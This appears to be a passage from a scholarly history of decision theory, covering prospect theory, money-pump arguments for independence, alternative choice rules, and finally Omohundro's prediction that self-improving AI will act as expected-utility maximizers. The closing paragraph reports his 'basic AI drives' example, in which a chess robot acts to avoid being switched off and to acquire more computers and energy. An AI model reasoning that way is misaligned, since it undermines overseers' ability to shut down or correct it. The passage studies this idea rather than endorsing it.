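Mongin says the Allais paradox became central to decision theory at about this time. Most theorists then treated it as a rough experiment that refuted expected utility, although Allais had meant it as an argument about rational people. Kahneman and Tversky's use of it fits this pattern, since they counted people's choices and did not ask people to justify them.

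### Values and decision weights

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. A person first frames the problem, which means forming a simplified picture of the options as gains and losses from some reference point, usually what the person has now. The person then evaluates each option. For an option that pays x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing, the value is

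π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y),

where v is the value of a gain or loss and π is a decision weight.

The value function flattens in both directions away from the reference point, so people tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) illustrated the importance of the reference point with two questions. One group imagined being $300 richer and chose between another $100 for certain and an even chance of another $200. The other group imagined being $500 richer and chose between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of losing $200. Including the initial amount, both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, but 72 percent of the first group took the certain amount and 64 percent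 of the second group gambled.

Decision weights resemble the slanted probabilities that Fellner had proposed for unknown decks of cards, except that they apply even when the experimenter states the odds. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. An impossible outcome has a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, but the weights for a probability and its complement, such as 34 and 66 percent, generally add up to less than 1.

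Some invented numbers show how this produces Allais's pattern. Let 2,400 pounds have a value of 1 and 2,500 a value of 1.03. Let the weights be 0.30 for a 33 percent chance, 0.305 for 34 percent and 0.56 for 66 percent. Then

A: 0.56 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.03 = 0.869

B: 1 × 1 = 1

C: 0.30 × 1.03 = 0.309

D: 0.305 × 1 = 0.305.

This person chooses B over A and C over D. Removing a 66 percent chance of winning 2,400 turns A into C and B into D. The change from A to C lowers the value by 0.56, while the change from B to D lowers it by 0.695, because B also loses its certainty.

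Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1986 that all the main alternatives to expected utility could account for Allais's paradox, and that the paradox therefore could not be used to choose between them. Evidence from framing set prospect theory apart from the others.

### How the norm survived

Kahneman and Tversky did not think prospect theory described reasonable behavior. They wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences, such as choosing a dominated option, and that people usually correct such choices when they notice the problem. The abstract of a technical-report version, *Prospect Theory. An Analysis of Decision Making Under Risk*, describes utility theory as the principles on which people "wish to base their decisions".

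That is a claim about people's wishes, and Tversky himself had evidence against it. In his 1974 experiment with Slovic, few people gave up Allais's choices. In a 1975 article he argued that whether a choice violates the axioms depends on what counts as a consequence. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed 2,400 pounds may be worse than getting nothing when no option was guaranteed. If these are two different consequences, someone can choose B and C without violating independence. But if theorists may always redescribe consequences, no choice violates the axioms and they give no guidance. Tversky concluded that theorists of rational choice cannot simply take people's valuations as given and check them for consistency. They also have to consider whether feelings such as regret are legitimate reasons.

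Prospect theory did not answer this question, because a descriptive theory only has to predict what people choose. *The Origin of Prospect Theory, or Testing the Intuitive Statistician* (Heukelom, 2005) traces this approach to Tversky's and Kahneman's earlier careers. Tversky came from mathematical psychology, which treated the mind as an intuitive statistician. Its researchers used decision theory to work out what a subject should choose, then compared this with what the subject did. Kahneman came from research on vision and measurement, where he spoke of errors and illusions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had noticed that assessors stayed confident in their ratings of officer candidates even though the ratings hardly predicted performance, and he named this "the illusion of validity".

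In those earlier cases, outside evidence showed that the subject's judgment was wrong. A ruler shows that the two lines are equal, and the officer school's reports showed that the ratings were poor. No such evidence shows that a person who chooses B and C has made an error. Researchers can call the choice an illusion only if they already accept the independence axiom as the standard.

### Why one theory cannot do both jobs

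By 1986 many theorists had responded to Allais by weakening independence, hoping to find a theory that was both rational and accurate. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this could not succeed. They ranked four principles behind expected utility from easiest to hardest to reject: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. Cancellation, their name for the idea that a result shared by both options should not affect the choice, underlies independence and the sure-thing principle. Invariance is the principle that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice.

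People violate even the strongest two. In one experiment 150 people made a pair of choices together:

| Choice | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| Gains | 25% chance to gain $1,000 | 16% |
| Losses | Lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Losses | 75% chance to lose $1,000 | 87% |

Seventy-three percent of respondents chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is better whether one wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined figures, everyone chose the better option.

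An acceptable norm must forbid choices that violate dominance or depend on how a question is worded, and an accurate description must allow for them, so no single theory can be both. This conclusion is hard to reject, because even Allais accepted dominance and nobody defends letting the wording decide the answer. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman showed the same respondents both versions of the disease problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in lives lost, many wanted to be consistent but also to keep their conflicting answers.

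The economist Mark Machina objected in 1982 that prospect theory was unacceptable even as a description because it implied violations of dominance. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do violate dominance. In one of their problems, 58 percent chose a dominated lottery when the display hid the dominance, and nobody did when the display made it obvious. They still changed the formula later. The version in Tversky and Kahneman (1992) no longer implies such violations by itself, and framing explains those that occur.

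The argument of 1986 separates norm from description, but it doesn't show that expected utility is the right norm. A theory could drop cancellation and still require dominance and invariance. Tversky and Kahneman had a further argument for keeping cancellation, which used three problems:

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, high chances | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
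| One stage, low chances | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| Two stages | 25% chance of reaching a certain $30 | 25% chance of reaching an 80% chance of $45 | 74% |

In the two-stage problem, people had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. The final probabilities were the same as in the problem with low chances, but people chose as if they had already reached the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that, as Savage had expected, people follow cancellation when they can easily see how it applies. Theories that simply drop cancellation cannot explain why people obey it in one format but not the other.

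This is a good point against those theories as descriptions, but a weaker defense of the norm. Tversky and Kahneman, who named the result the pseudo-certainty effect, themselves held that the two-stage format makes $30 look certain when the chance of getting it is 25 percent. A defender of Allais can say that this format misleads people and that the one-stage format shows what they really want. People also do not always follow the sure-thing principle when the display is clear, since many in the later Osnabrück experiment violated it even with numbered tickets in front of them.

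Tversky and Kahneman also answered economists who expected incentives, learning or markets to make people's choices rational. Money makes people pay attention, they wrote, but it does not remove an error that attention cannot detect, just as a reward would not dispel an optical illusion. Learning requires quick and accurate feedback, which important decisions often don't provide. Even experienced racetrack bettors, playing for real money, underestimated the chance that a favorite would finish second or third, and the error was large enough for others to profit from it. Markets may still correct some errors, but the burden of proof is on economists who assume that they do, as Sugden (1991) also implied when he wrote that a norm can predict behavior only if people have some real tendency to act rationally.

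### One decision from three standpoints

People who fall short of a norm they accept may be able to get help. Raiffa had spent years at Harvard Business School teaching decision analysis, the practice of helping clients work through hard choices. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky put this work in a separate category, which they called prescriptive. They judged a descriptive model by how well it fits observed choices, a normative model by whether it is an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive model by whether it helps people decide better. Many earlier authors, including Tversky and Kahneman in 1986, had used "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably.

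Their main example is a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. Treatment A kills some patients at once but gives more of them a long life:

| Result | A, per 100 patients | B, per 100 patients | A, shared results removed | B, shared results removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dies later in the first year | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Dies in years two to five | 32 | 53 | 0 | 21 |
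| Lives beyond five years | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 |

The descriptive finding is that wording affects choice. Among patients, graduate students and physicians who imagined having the disease, 37 percent preferred treatment B when they read the figures as survival rates and 61 percent when they read them as death rates. Both wordings contain the same information, so from the normative standpoint they should lead to the same choice, but this requirement does not determine which treatment to choose. Most people who learned that their answers conflicted were willing to change one but were unsure which.

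The prescriptive question is how to help a particular patient, whom Bell and colleagues call Ms. Jones. Her adviser might show her both wordings, then ask her to imagine 100 balls, each labeled with a result for A and a result for B. The two results can be the same on 78 of the balls, and the adviser suggests ignoring those. The last two columns of the table show the other 22. To simplify the choice, the adviser makes A slightly worse, with death during treatment on 11 balls and survival beyond five years on 11, and B slightly better, with death in years two to five on all 22. The adviser then asks whether she would give up a certainty of living one to five years for an even chance of dying during treatment or living longer than five. If she would, she prefers the worsened A to the improved B, so she should prefer the real A to the real B.

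This is Savage's table of tickets in a medical setting, and Hagen's objection applies too, because the adviser chose how to pair the labels. Bell and colleagues acknowledged another difficulty, which is that Ms. Jones might ask whether she would learn what the other label on her ball said, because knowing what she had missed could affect how she felt. They left the adviser to decide how to deal with such a reaction, even if the adviser thinks she shouldn't have it.

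### What the new category added for decision analysts

The prescriptive category gave analysts a reason to study how they question clients. In the usual theory, people have preferences between all options, and a theorist deduces their utilities and probabilities from these. Analysts work in the opposite direction, asking about a few simple imaginary choices, pointing out inconsistencies, and gradually building up numbers that the client is willing to apply to the real decision. Bell and colleagues called it a "Platonic myth" that these numbers already exist in the client's mind and the analyst only has to uncover them.

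An analyst often doesn't need a client's full set of preferences. If the client cannot say whether some figure is 10, 15 or 20, and the decision would change only at 40, the uncertainty doesn't matter. In other cases the analyst can help the client examine a feeling. Bell and colleagues imagine a Ms. Smith whose earlier answers imply that she should prefer an even chance of $10,000 to a certain $2,000. She still wants the $2,000, because she would feel terrible if she gambled and got nothing. The analyst might ask how much she would pay to be free of that regret, and whether she has also considered how pleased she would be to win. She may or may not then find that the regret matters less than she thought.

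Bell and colleagues admitted that they had no good evidence that people who use such methods do better in life. They also recognized that clever questioning can lead clients to give consistent answers that do not reflect what they want. By their own criterion, the prescriptive use of expected utility was still largely unproven. The three categories nevertheless became standard, and *Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) presents them as the three related forms of research that make up the field.

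### Does the division hold?

The division usefully stops people from defending a theory with the wrong kind of evidence. Choice rates of 82 and 83 percent count against expected utility as a description, however appealing its axioms are, but they don't by themselves count against it as a norm.

But a norm that choices cannot refute needs other support. D. Wade Hands, a historian and philosopher of economics, argues that behavioral economists took their norm from psychologists, who had used rational choice theory as a benchmark for experiments without examining whether it deserved that role. Heukelom's account of mathematical psychology fits this view, but the view leaves out much of the history of expected utility. Economists such as Marschak and Samuelson had argued about the norm since 1950, and Tversky had examined it in 1974 and 1975. Hands's criticism applies better to what happened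 afterward, when researchers counted departures from the theory as biases and seldom returned to Tversky's questions.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection in 2016. They argued that economists who use psychology to advise governments picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to undo the distortion. Infante and his coauthors found no psychological evidence for such an agent. They imagined someone who never makes a mistake in reasoning but whose desire for cake or fruit depends on how a cafeteria displays them. Better reasoning would not reveal which one this person really prefers, because there may be no such underlying preference.

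In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct the utilities that analysts infer from people's answers, and then using expected utility to recommend a decision. In the earlier example, Anna's utility for $40 was 0.6 because she found it as good as a 60 percent chance of $100. If she gives a 60 percent chance a weight of only 0.5, the corrected utility is 0.5. The analyst will then advise her to give up the $40 for a 55 percent chance of $100, although she has said that she would want at least 60 percent. This may be good advice if Anna has misjudged what 60 percent means, but if she values certainty for the reasons Allais gave, the analyst has replaced her preference with another one.

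The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his coauthors that economists can correct apparent mistakes without believing in an inner agent, because the corrected preferences may just be the best available evidence of what would serve a person's interests. Bell and colleagues had also rejected hidden utilities well before this dispute. They relied on a client who helps build the numbers and can refuse the result. Governments usually cannot work this way because they set one rule for millions of people, so the inner-agent objection applies more strongly to public policy than to decision analysis with a willing client.

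Policies that correct people's choices therefore need different amounts of justification. A hospital has to describe its treatments somehow, and giving both survival and death rates doesn't override anyone's choice. But suppose a government steers workers away from a guaranteed pension and toward one that pays slightly more on average but carries a small risk of paying much less. If the workers have misunderstood the risk, explaining it may be enough. If they understand it and still want the guarantee, the government needs a reason to treat their preference as an error. Prospect theory predicts the preference, but that doesn't show it is an error.

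## Since 1988: is expected utility the right norm?

Anyone who calls the workers' preference an error needs a reason that would also persuade people who don't find the axioms appealing. The strongest reason defenders of independence have offered is that people who violate it do badly by their own standards when they make several choices in a row. Samuelson argued along these lines in 1952, Raiffa applied the idea to Allais's lotteries in 1968, and the economist Peter Hammond turned it into a theorem in 1988.

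### Allais's lotteries with a draw before the choice

Suppose that Claire has the preferences Allais defended. She prefers p₁, a certain 100 million francs, to q₁, and she prefers q₂, a 10 percent chance of 500 million, to p₂, an 11 percent chance of 100 million. If someone simply offers her either 100 million francs or ℓ, the lottery with ten chances in eleven of 500 million, she takes the 100 million. Now suppose that a draw takes place before she has to choose:

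| Version | 89 percent event | 11 percent event |
|---|---|---|
| With a consolation prize | 100 million | Claire chooses 100 million or ℓ |
| Without a consolation prize | Nothing | Claire chooses 100 million or ℓ |

Without a consolation prize, planning to take ℓ gives Claire q₂, and planning to take the 100 million gives her p₂. She prefers q₂, so before the draw she plans to take ℓ. But if the 11 percent event happens, she has to choose between 100 million for certain and ℓ, which might pay nothing, and she takes the 100 million. Because she would switch, the lottery she actually faces before the draw is p₂ instead of q₂.

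With a consolation prize, Claire wants the 100 million both before and after the draw, so she has no conflict. The conflict instead arises for someone who shares Allais's preferences but would rather have ℓ than 100 million. They plan to take the 100 million but later want ℓ.

A dealer could make money from Claire. Suppose she already owns q₂, and the dealer tells her all his offers in advance. If she pays him 1,000 francs now, he will go away. If she refuses and the 11 percent event happens, he will offer her 100 million in exchange for ℓ. Claire knows she would accept, so refusing to pay would leave her with p₂. She prefers q₂ minus 1,000 francs to p₂, so she pays. She could have kept q₂ for nothing by refusing both offers, so paying leaves her 1,000 francs poorer however the draws turn out.

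The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a scheme of this form and another that works whatever the person thinks of ℓ. In the second scheme, a fair coin gives Claire p₂ on heads and q₁ on tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to exchange p₂ for q₂, or q₁ for p₁, for 2,000 francs. Claire would accept either exchange. But a coin toss between q₂ and p₁ offers the same chances as her original one, namely 50 percent for 100 million, 5 percent for 500 million and 45 percent for nothing. Seeing that she will pay 2,000 francs for no improvement, she pays 1,000 at the start to cancel the offers. The scheme develops the coin toss that Raiffa used against Ellsberg's majority in 1961, and it works on them too if they agree that the coin removes the ambiguity.

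### What the argument assumes

Hammond's theorem, as he later summarized it in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, rests on three axioms, none of which mentions dealers. A person's behavior must be defined for every finite sequence of choices and chance events with positive probabilities. The person must choose the same way at a given point whether or not other events came before it. The results they reach must depend only on which results were available, not on the order of choices and draws. These axioms imply complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. With continuity added, the person maximizes expected utility. Claire satisfies the second axiom, since she takes the 100 million in both versions, but she violates the third, because she would have chosen q₂ if she could have settled everything at the start.

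The case against Claire's payment to the dealer needs a longer list of assumptions:

1. Claire knows all the offers in advance, and her preferences don't change.
2. She predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
3. What she can rationally choose at any point depends only on what she can still get from there. Gustafsson's name for this is decision-tree separability.
4. If she prefers one option to another, she would still prefer it after paying some small amount.
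5. She values a lottery in two stages the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final chances.
6. It is irrational to pay for something that she knew she could keep for free by refusing every offer.
7. The sequence of offers is possible.
8. If her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The coin scheme also requires her to prefer a lottery to the same lottery with every result made worse by a fixed sum. Most critics of independence accept this. To defend independence in full, Gustafsson also has to rule out preferring one lottery to another while being indifferent between mixtures of them with a third. For this he needs a stronger dominance principle, as well as completeness and transitivity, which he defends with separate money pumps.

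Some older money pumps also required people to stay rational, and to trust that they would, even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson's schemes avoid this requirement because the victim pays at the first step and the trading ends there.

The last assumption in the list is open to doubt. Such dealers hardly exist, and experimenters have found that people don't let others exploit them in this way for long. Gustafsson replies that people who escape by changing their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. That is fair if they do change them. But someone who never meets such a dealer loses nothing, and still needs a reason to accept that a merely possible loss makes their preferences irrational now.

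Critics also object that money-pump arguments prove too much, since an endless series of trades could exploit even an expected utility maximizer. For example, a dealer might keep offering a larger sum in exchange for a smaller one. Each trade looks like an improvement, but the dealer takes everything back, plus a fee, from anyone who never stops. Gustafsson answers that anyone who foresees accepting all the later trades has a good reason to refuse the first.

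### How Claire could keep her preferences

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews the main ways of handling such conflicts, starting with an example Hammond published in 1976. A man would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but he knows that once he starts he will want to continue. A myopic man starts, expects to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated man predicts this and never starts. A resolute man starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather continue.

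If Claire is sophisticated, she either pays the dealer or accepts p₂. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that this is no sign of irrationality, because q₂ without a fee was never really available to her, since she can't now make her later self take ℓ. Gustafsson agrees that paying is her best choice at that moment, but he criticizes the preferences that made the free option unavailable. This reply therefore leaves Claire knowingly paying the fee or accepting a result she likes less.

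The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute Claire refuses to pay and, if the 11 percent event happens, takes ℓ because that was her plan, so she gets q₂ for free. But it is hard to explain why she should follow the plan when she would now rather have the 100 million. Gustafsson considers several answers. If she acts against her preference, she chooses something she thinks worse, all things considered. If adopting the plan changes her preference, she has given up the preferences McClennen was trying to defend. If adopting it makes her unable to take the 100 million, she has an option that the original problem did not include, and the dealer could charge for that too. If she values keeping to plans for its own sake, she is letting a past decision count after the reasons for it have gone.

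The economist Mark Machina questioned the separability assumption directly in 1989. In his view, Claire has no reason to value ℓ after the draw as if the draw had never taken place. She has lived through an 89 percent risk of getting nothing. That risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it still matters to someone with her preferences. So she can take ℓ, as she planned, if there is no consolation prize, and the 100 million if there is one. Unlike McClennen's agent, she never acts against her preference, and the dealer gets nothing.

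Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin. When the coin favors her daughter, she does not want to toss it again, although the children and the treat are the same as before. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat her daughter won fairly is a different outcome from one her mother simply gave her. By contrast, Claire's 100 million francs buy the same things in both versions.

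Machina could say that the risk Claire took is part of what happened to her. Perea makes a related point about games in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*: a player may care about what people would have done at points the game never reached, as well as what they did. But if every difference in history makes a different outcome, no sequence of choices can violate independence, which is the problem Tversky raised in 1975. Gustafsson would separate two outcomes only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. This keeps the axiom from becoming empty, but it requires a judgment about which preferences are rational, and Machina and Gustafsson disagree about that. On Machina's position, an adviser also can't tell Claire what to choose without knowing which past risks still matter to her, and how far back they go.

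The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that the case against people like Claire depends on an unclear idea of what they are trying to achieve. If Claire cares about the risks themselves, paying the dealer serves her aims before the draw, taking the 100 million would serve them after it, and neither choice is a mistake. But this view makes it hard to criticize almost any choice. For example, a man who loves certainty enough could prefer a small sure prize to a gamble that pays more whatever happens.

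Suppose instead that Claire cares only about what she ends up with. Then the fee is a loss. But her preference between the 100 million and ℓ is now only an opinion about how to pursue money, and a reasonable person could prefer either. She can ignore that preference and take ℓ without being irrational. Thoma concludes that neither view requires Claire to adopt preferences that satisfy independence, although doing so is one good way to avoid the fee.

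Gustafsson would deny that Claire can rationally ignore her own settled preference. Thoma's argument is persuasive against the claim that independence is *required*, because Claire avoids the fee if she is willing to depart from one preference between two risks. But if preferences between risks are optional in this way, a defender of Allais can say only that his choices are permissible, not that anyone has to make them.

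### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Someone who gives up expected utility needs another rule. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, compares replacing expected utility to replacing Euclid's geometry, which physicists did when they found that another geometry describes the universe better. As the comparison suggests, a theory without one of the axioms can be consistent. But physicists could test geometries against measurements of space, and no similar measurement can show which risks people ought to take.

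The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed the best-known alternative for known probabilities in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It resembles a descriptive theory that Quiggin had published in 1982. To a person's utilities and probabilities, Buchak adds a function r that represents how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the value of a lottery is

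u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 percent chance gets a weight of only 25 percent.

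Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p². Then

p₁: 1

q₁: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

p₂: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

q₂: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02.

This person chooses p₁ and q₂, as Allais described. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would choose q₁ (1.09 against 1) and q₂ (0.20 against 0.11). Taking the riskier option lowers the chance of winning at least 100 million by one percentage point. The loss is 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100 to 99 percent, and 0.0021 when it falls from 11 to 10 percent. In both cases the gain from a chance at 500 million is 0.01.

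Buchak doesn't think this person misjudges the probabilities. She holds that rationality lets people decide, within limits, how far to trade a better worst case for a chance at something more. Thoma illustrates the idea with the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes each one equally. He can keep 40 cookies or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. Under expected utility theory, he should toss the coin, since its expected value is 50 cookies. With r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 25, so he keeps his 40. A defender of expected utility has to say either that the Monster has made a mistake or that he cares about something besides cookies.

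Buchak's rule respects stochastic dominance, so it never recommends a lottery with plainly worse chances. But the dealer's argument still applies to it. For the person in the example, ℓ is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than a certain 100 million is worth. With a consolation prize, this person plans to take the 100 million but wants ℓ after the draw, so they need one of the replies that Claire needed. With this r, the rule doesn't produce Allais's common ratio pattern, though it can with other functions, because reducing two probabilities by the same factor reduces their weights by a common factor.

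### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Accommodating Ellsberg's choices requires a different change to expected utility theory, because no single set of probabilities fits them. In Buchak's theory, someone who prefers "red" to "black" must think red more likely, and so must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the most influential alternative in 1989. In their theory, a person has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions. The value of an act f is its lowest expected utility on any distribution in the set:

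V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where s runs over the possible states. The person chooses the act with the highest value, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility.

For the three-color urn, let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The table gives the values for someone who considers any number of black balls possible and for someone who is confident that there are between 20 and 40:

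| Bet | 0 to 60 black balls | 20 to 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both people choose "red" and "black or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. The rule Ellsberg proposed in 1961 is a special case. It gives the values in the last column when ρ is 2/3 and the best estimate is equal chances.

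Gilboa and Schmeidler added a representation theorem. They kept complete ordering, continuity and dominance, but applied independence only when the third option in a mixture pays the same in every state. They also required that mixing two equally good acts never makes the person worse off. This requirement fits Ellsberg's remark that a coin toss can protect someone who has to bet on an unknown urn. Their work was the kind of mathematical improvement Savage had asked Fellner about in 1963.

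Like Ellsberg's own rule, the theory doesn't permit Allais's choices, because it becomes expected utility when the probabilities are known. Someone who thinks both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices are reasonable would have to combine a set of probabilities with something like Buchak's risk function r.

### Would a rational person refuse free information?

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists consider absurd, such as refusing free information.

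The worst-case rule can produce this in the three-color problem. Suppose a man with the wider set of distributions is about to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and someone offers to tell him first whether the ball is yellow. If it is, he wins with either bet. If it isn't, he must choose between red and black. He updates every distribution in his set, so the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. He bets on red. Listening would therefore leave him with "red or yellow", which he now values at 1/3, while refusing to listen lets him choose "black or yellow", which he values at 2/3. If his utility is proportional to money, he will pay up to $33 not to hear the answer.

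He could avoid this by sticking to "black or yellow" whatever he hears. But then a yellow ball that he knows nobody has drawn would affect his choice between red and black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared this to letting a sunk cost affect a decision. They thought Ellsberg's respondents were more likely applying a good habit where it didn't apply. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more or can change the odds, so suspicion is sensible, but nobody can manipulate Ellsberg's urn after the bet.

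Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same journal issue that the man still values information, but also values the chance to commit himself, which he loses if he receives the information before he chooses. This is the sophisticated reply in another setting. It explains why the man pays, but he still pays the same amount. Klaus Nehring took a position between the two sides. He agreed that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he thought that rational people without definite probabilities should look for choices that do well across the probabilities they consider possible, even if this makes their choices somewhat less consistent.

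Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples also relied on an assumption about what people would do after an irrational choice. Gustafsson's schemes avoid that assumption, so his version of the argument is harder to answer, although a person who keeps to plans or takes past risks into account can still reject it.

### Do Savage's axioms define rationality?

Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite argued in the same issue that it is sometimes more rational to violate Savage's axioms than to satisfy them. As Suppes had noted in 1959, the axioms allow even unreasonable probabilities. Someone who is certain, for no reason, that all 60 unknown balls are yellow satisfies every axiom, while someone who admits to having no basis for a number and chooses cautiously may not. Gilboa and his coauthors thought that a rational person needs to be able to justify their beliefs as well as be consistent, and that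 these aims can conflict when evidence is scarce. People then have to compromise, as they do between conflicting moral principles.

They also questioned how much Savage asks people to compare. Suppose a patient has two possible treatments, each of which may succeed or fail. Defining a state by what each treatment would do gives four states. Savage's theory then requires preferences among all 16 ways of assigning success or failure to those states, although only two correspond to real treatments. With four treatments, there are 16 states and 65,536 such assignments. In their view, the axioms are more convincing when the states occur naturally, like the color of a ball, than when a theorist has to construct them this way.

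Their point about justification is a good objection to treating consistency as the whole of rationality, but a weaker defense of the worst-case rule. That rule needs a range of probabilities, which the evidence rarely settles either. Someone who can't justify a single figure for the number of black balls may find it just as hard to justify a range from 20 to 40. Ellsberg's description of the urn supports only the full range, from 0 to 60, and applying the rule to that range makes people very cautious.

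Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) responded to Gilboa's proposal to let people judge the rationality of their own choices, under which they may regret following an axiom as well as breaking one. Hammond would have them ask whether they could have foreseen regretting the results. His example is Savage's car buyer, who could have foreseen that he would regret paying so much for the radio. Hammond proved that people who avoid such predictable regrets in every finite sequence of choices must have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. He concluded that both Allais's and Ellsberg's patterns are irrational.

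The theorem depends on how Hammond defines a regrettable result. For any two results, a single ranking determines which one the person would regret choosing, and lotteries that are already over cannot change that ranking. Claire can accept this and give up her preference for q₂ or for p₁. Machina's version of Claire would not accept it, since she would regret taking ℓ if there had been a consolation prize but not if there had been none. Hammond's theorem assumes that finished lotteries don't matter, so she needs a separate argument for that assumption.

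## 2007 to 2017: from how agents ought to choose to how AI systems will choose

Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether preferences like Claire's are irrational. Since 2007, several writers on artificial intelligence have used the argument against such preferences to predict that very capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. They reason that a system that doesn't will suffer losses as a result, and that someone or something will then correct the fault.

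### Omohundro's self-improving machines

At a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that AI systems that improve themselves would come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory. His company was working on programs that understand and improve themselves. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he said that economists had already described what such programs would be like after many rounds of improvement, and he credited von Neumann and Morgenstern, then Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. He thought it ironic that economists call their rational agent *Homo economicus*, since it is a poor model of human behavior, and he expected it to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people". In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007),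 the paper behind the talk, he wrote that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's economics.

Omohundro did not think the axioms alone justified this. Earlier theorists, he said, had started with things "you had to agree to if you were rational in their opinion". An AI that had developed in some complicated way might not obey any such list. He found it more convincing to show that disobeying the axioms leads to losses, so he restated the argument in terms of what he called vulnerabilities. A system has a vulnerability if something can use up its time, space, matter or energy with no benefit by the system's own standards. For example, someone with circular preferences among three cities could drive around them all day, wasting fuel even if nobody profits from it. When outcomes are uncertain, the vulnerability is a set of bets that the system will accept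 but that loses money whatever happens. According to Omohundro, a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro illustrated the difference between evolution and self-improvement with a bird that saw its reflection in a car's bumper, took it for a rival, and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring. Evolution removes faults only in situations that occur, whereas a self-improving program could look for faults in situations it had never met. He explained human irrationality in the same way, saying that it is limited to situations that were rare in our evolutionary past. He gave no evidence for this, and it is doubtful, because people must have been choosing between safe and risky options for as long as they have hunted for food.

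In March 2008 Omohundro presented a second paper, "The Basic AI Drives", at a conference in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he added the condition that a system will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition limits the prediction more than it seems to. Suppose a fault could cost a system $1 million, but there is only a one in a billion chance that anyone will ever exploit it. The expected loss is a tenth of a cent, so the system should leave the fault alone if finding and repairing it would cost more than that.

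The drives in the title are aims that a system would have without anyone programming them in. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it will win 10,000 games if it stays on but none if someone switches it off now. A 1 percent chance of being switched off then lowers its expected wins by 100, so it will give up anything less than 100 wins to remove that risk. For similar reasons it will try to get more computers and energy. Omohundro thought almost every sufficiently powerful system would behave like this unless its designers were very careful.

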